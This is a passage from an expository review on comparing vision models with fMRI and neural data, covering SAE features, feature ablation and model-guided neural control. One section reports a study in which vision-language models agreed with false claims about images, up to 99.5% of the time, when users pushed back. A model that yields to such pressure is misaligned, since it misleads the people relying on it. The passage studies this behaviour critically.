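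The dimensions also predicted responses better than categories such as "bird" or "vehicle" did. In higher visual areas, both explained the same 19% of the explainable variance in a typical voxel. The dimensions alone explained another 10%, and the categories alone another 2%. Part of that advantage may come from the vision model CLIP. The original judgements covered just one photograph of each object, so the researchers used CLIP to estimate the dimensions for every photograph shown in the scanner. A category label is the same for all photographs of an apple, but CLIP's estimates can reflect whether the apple is red or green.

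When researchers match SAE features to voxels, they label each feature by looking at the images that activate it most. In Contier and colleagues' study, the dimensions had already predicted people's choices before anyone compared them with brain activity. That makes the dimensions' labels more trustworthy as descriptions of what matters to people, though Contier and colleagues leave open whether the matching brain activity causes those choices.

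In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) found a similar link using whole scenes. People's similarity judgements of images predicted patterns of visual brain activity, and so did their similarity judgements of sentences describing those images. Both predictions were strongest in the occipitotemporal cortex, which includes the higher object areas.

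The broad categories that may make a model interpretable are therefore visible in fMRI. But an encoding model can reweight a network's activations, so a network can score well without being organised around those categories.

### V1–V3 alignment and resistance to false claims

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested whether fMRI alignment predicts how well a model resists pressure to contradict what an image shows. They compared 12 vision-language models (models that answer questions about images), ranging from 256 million to 10 billion parameters.

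The researchers first used each model's vision component to predict fMRI responses from the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Then they gave every full model 6,400 false claims about images, such as that a visible dog was not there. If a model's reply rejected the claim, they applied more pressure in a second message. The models' final rates of agreement with the false claims ranged from 3.7% to 99.5%.

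Models that better predicted early visual cortex tended to agree with fewer false claims. The correlation was −0.441, or about 19% of the variance between models. Despite the paper's title, the region included hV4 as well as V1 to V3. For all the visual areas together, the correlation was −0.255 and not significant.

Shah and colleagues checked that no single model was responsible for the negative correlation by leaving out each model in turn. The correlation stayed negative, ranging from −0.531 to −0.325. A bootstrap gave a 95% interval from −0.740 to −0.031. But their permutation test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.071, and the standard formula for a correlation across 12 models gives a 95% interval from −0.81 to 0.18, which includes zero.

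They also paired six brain regions with five kinds of false claim. Of the 30 correlations, only the one between early visual cortex and denying that an object was present had a p-value below 0.05 (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). Chance alone would produce one or two such results on average, and this one was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

The researchers suggest that an accurate record of edges and positions gives a model a "visual anchor" against false claims. But they averaged the vision component's activations over all positions in the image before comparing them with the brain. Averaging removes much of the information about position, which V1 represents in detail, so the alignment score is a poor test of their explanation.

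The measure of resistance is also flawed because every claim was false, so a model that always answered "disagree" would appear perfectly resistant without using the image. Adding true claims would reveal such a model. The two LFM-2-VL models, with 1.6 and 8 billion parameters, had identical agreement rates at every stage, which suggests that their answers may have depended more on the wording than on the images.

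A correlation across models cannot show that brain alignment causes resistance, because the models also differ in their language components and training. Qwen2-VL-2B had the best early visual score (0.362) but ended up agreeing with 73.1% of false claims, while its successor Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a lower score (0.340) and agreed with 8.5%. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that early visual alignment falls when networks learn from labels, so it is not a simple sign of better-trained vision either. Shah and colleagues propose fine-tuning vision components towards V1–V3 responses and measuring resistance again, which would be a much stronger test.

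### Changing a model's own features

Brain data can show that a feature varies with a voxel's response, and ratings can show that people recognise the feature, but neither shows whether the model uses it. Researchers can test that by changing the feature inside the model and seeing what happens to the output.

With an SAE, this takes a small edit to a layer's activations. If a feature has strength z and direction d, changing its strength to z′ gives

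a′ = a + (z′ − z)d

Here a is the original activation vector, and the rest of the network runs on a′. Setting z′ to zero removes the feature and leaves everything else in the layer unchanged, including anything the SAE did not reconstruct.

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a ferry a score of 6.0 for "boat". It has one feature for hulls and another for water, and people can easily locate and name both. Removing the hull feature lowers the score to 5.5, but removing the water feature lowers it to 2.0. The model relies mostly on the water, so it may fail on a boat in a car park. Both features could match voxels in the same brain area, and no amount of fMRI data would show which one the model depends on.

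*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets three requirements for explaining a vision model: explanations that people can understand, controlled experiments to test them, and precise intervention. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle similarly propose measuring alignment through causal perturbation, and they distinguish encoding information from representing it in a stronger sense.

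An edit can show that a feature matters even if its label is wrong. The "water" feature might respond to large blue areas instead, which only suitable test images would reveal. Removing a feature may also have little effect if another one carries the same information. The SAEs in the six-model study reconstructed between 71% and 90% of the variance in the activations, so those models may use information that none of the SAE features capture.

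Researchers can also test how well a model describes the brain by using it to control neurons. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist deliberately misleading images. The two predicted responses in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to create images intended to raise or lower activity at a recording site by set amounts. Images from the robust version controlled the neurons precisely, and much better than images from the ordinary version did.

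*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* explains such gaps mathematically. Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds only to an object's shape, which has a variance of 1 across natural photographs, while fine texture varies independently with a variance of 0.01. If a model wrongly predicts the response as shape + 3 × texture, its predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.96, because texture hardly varies. But an image designed to maximise the model's prediction will change texture three times as much as shape. For the same total change, it drives the neuron only 32% as strongly as an image that changes shape alone.

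fMRI could reveal such a failure if researchers showed the designed images to people in a scanner, though only for the pooled activity of a voxel. Testing what the activity does for perception requires changing the brain itself. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a model to choose where to stimulate the higher visual cortex of two macaques, and the stimulation significantly changed what they perceived during a recognition task.
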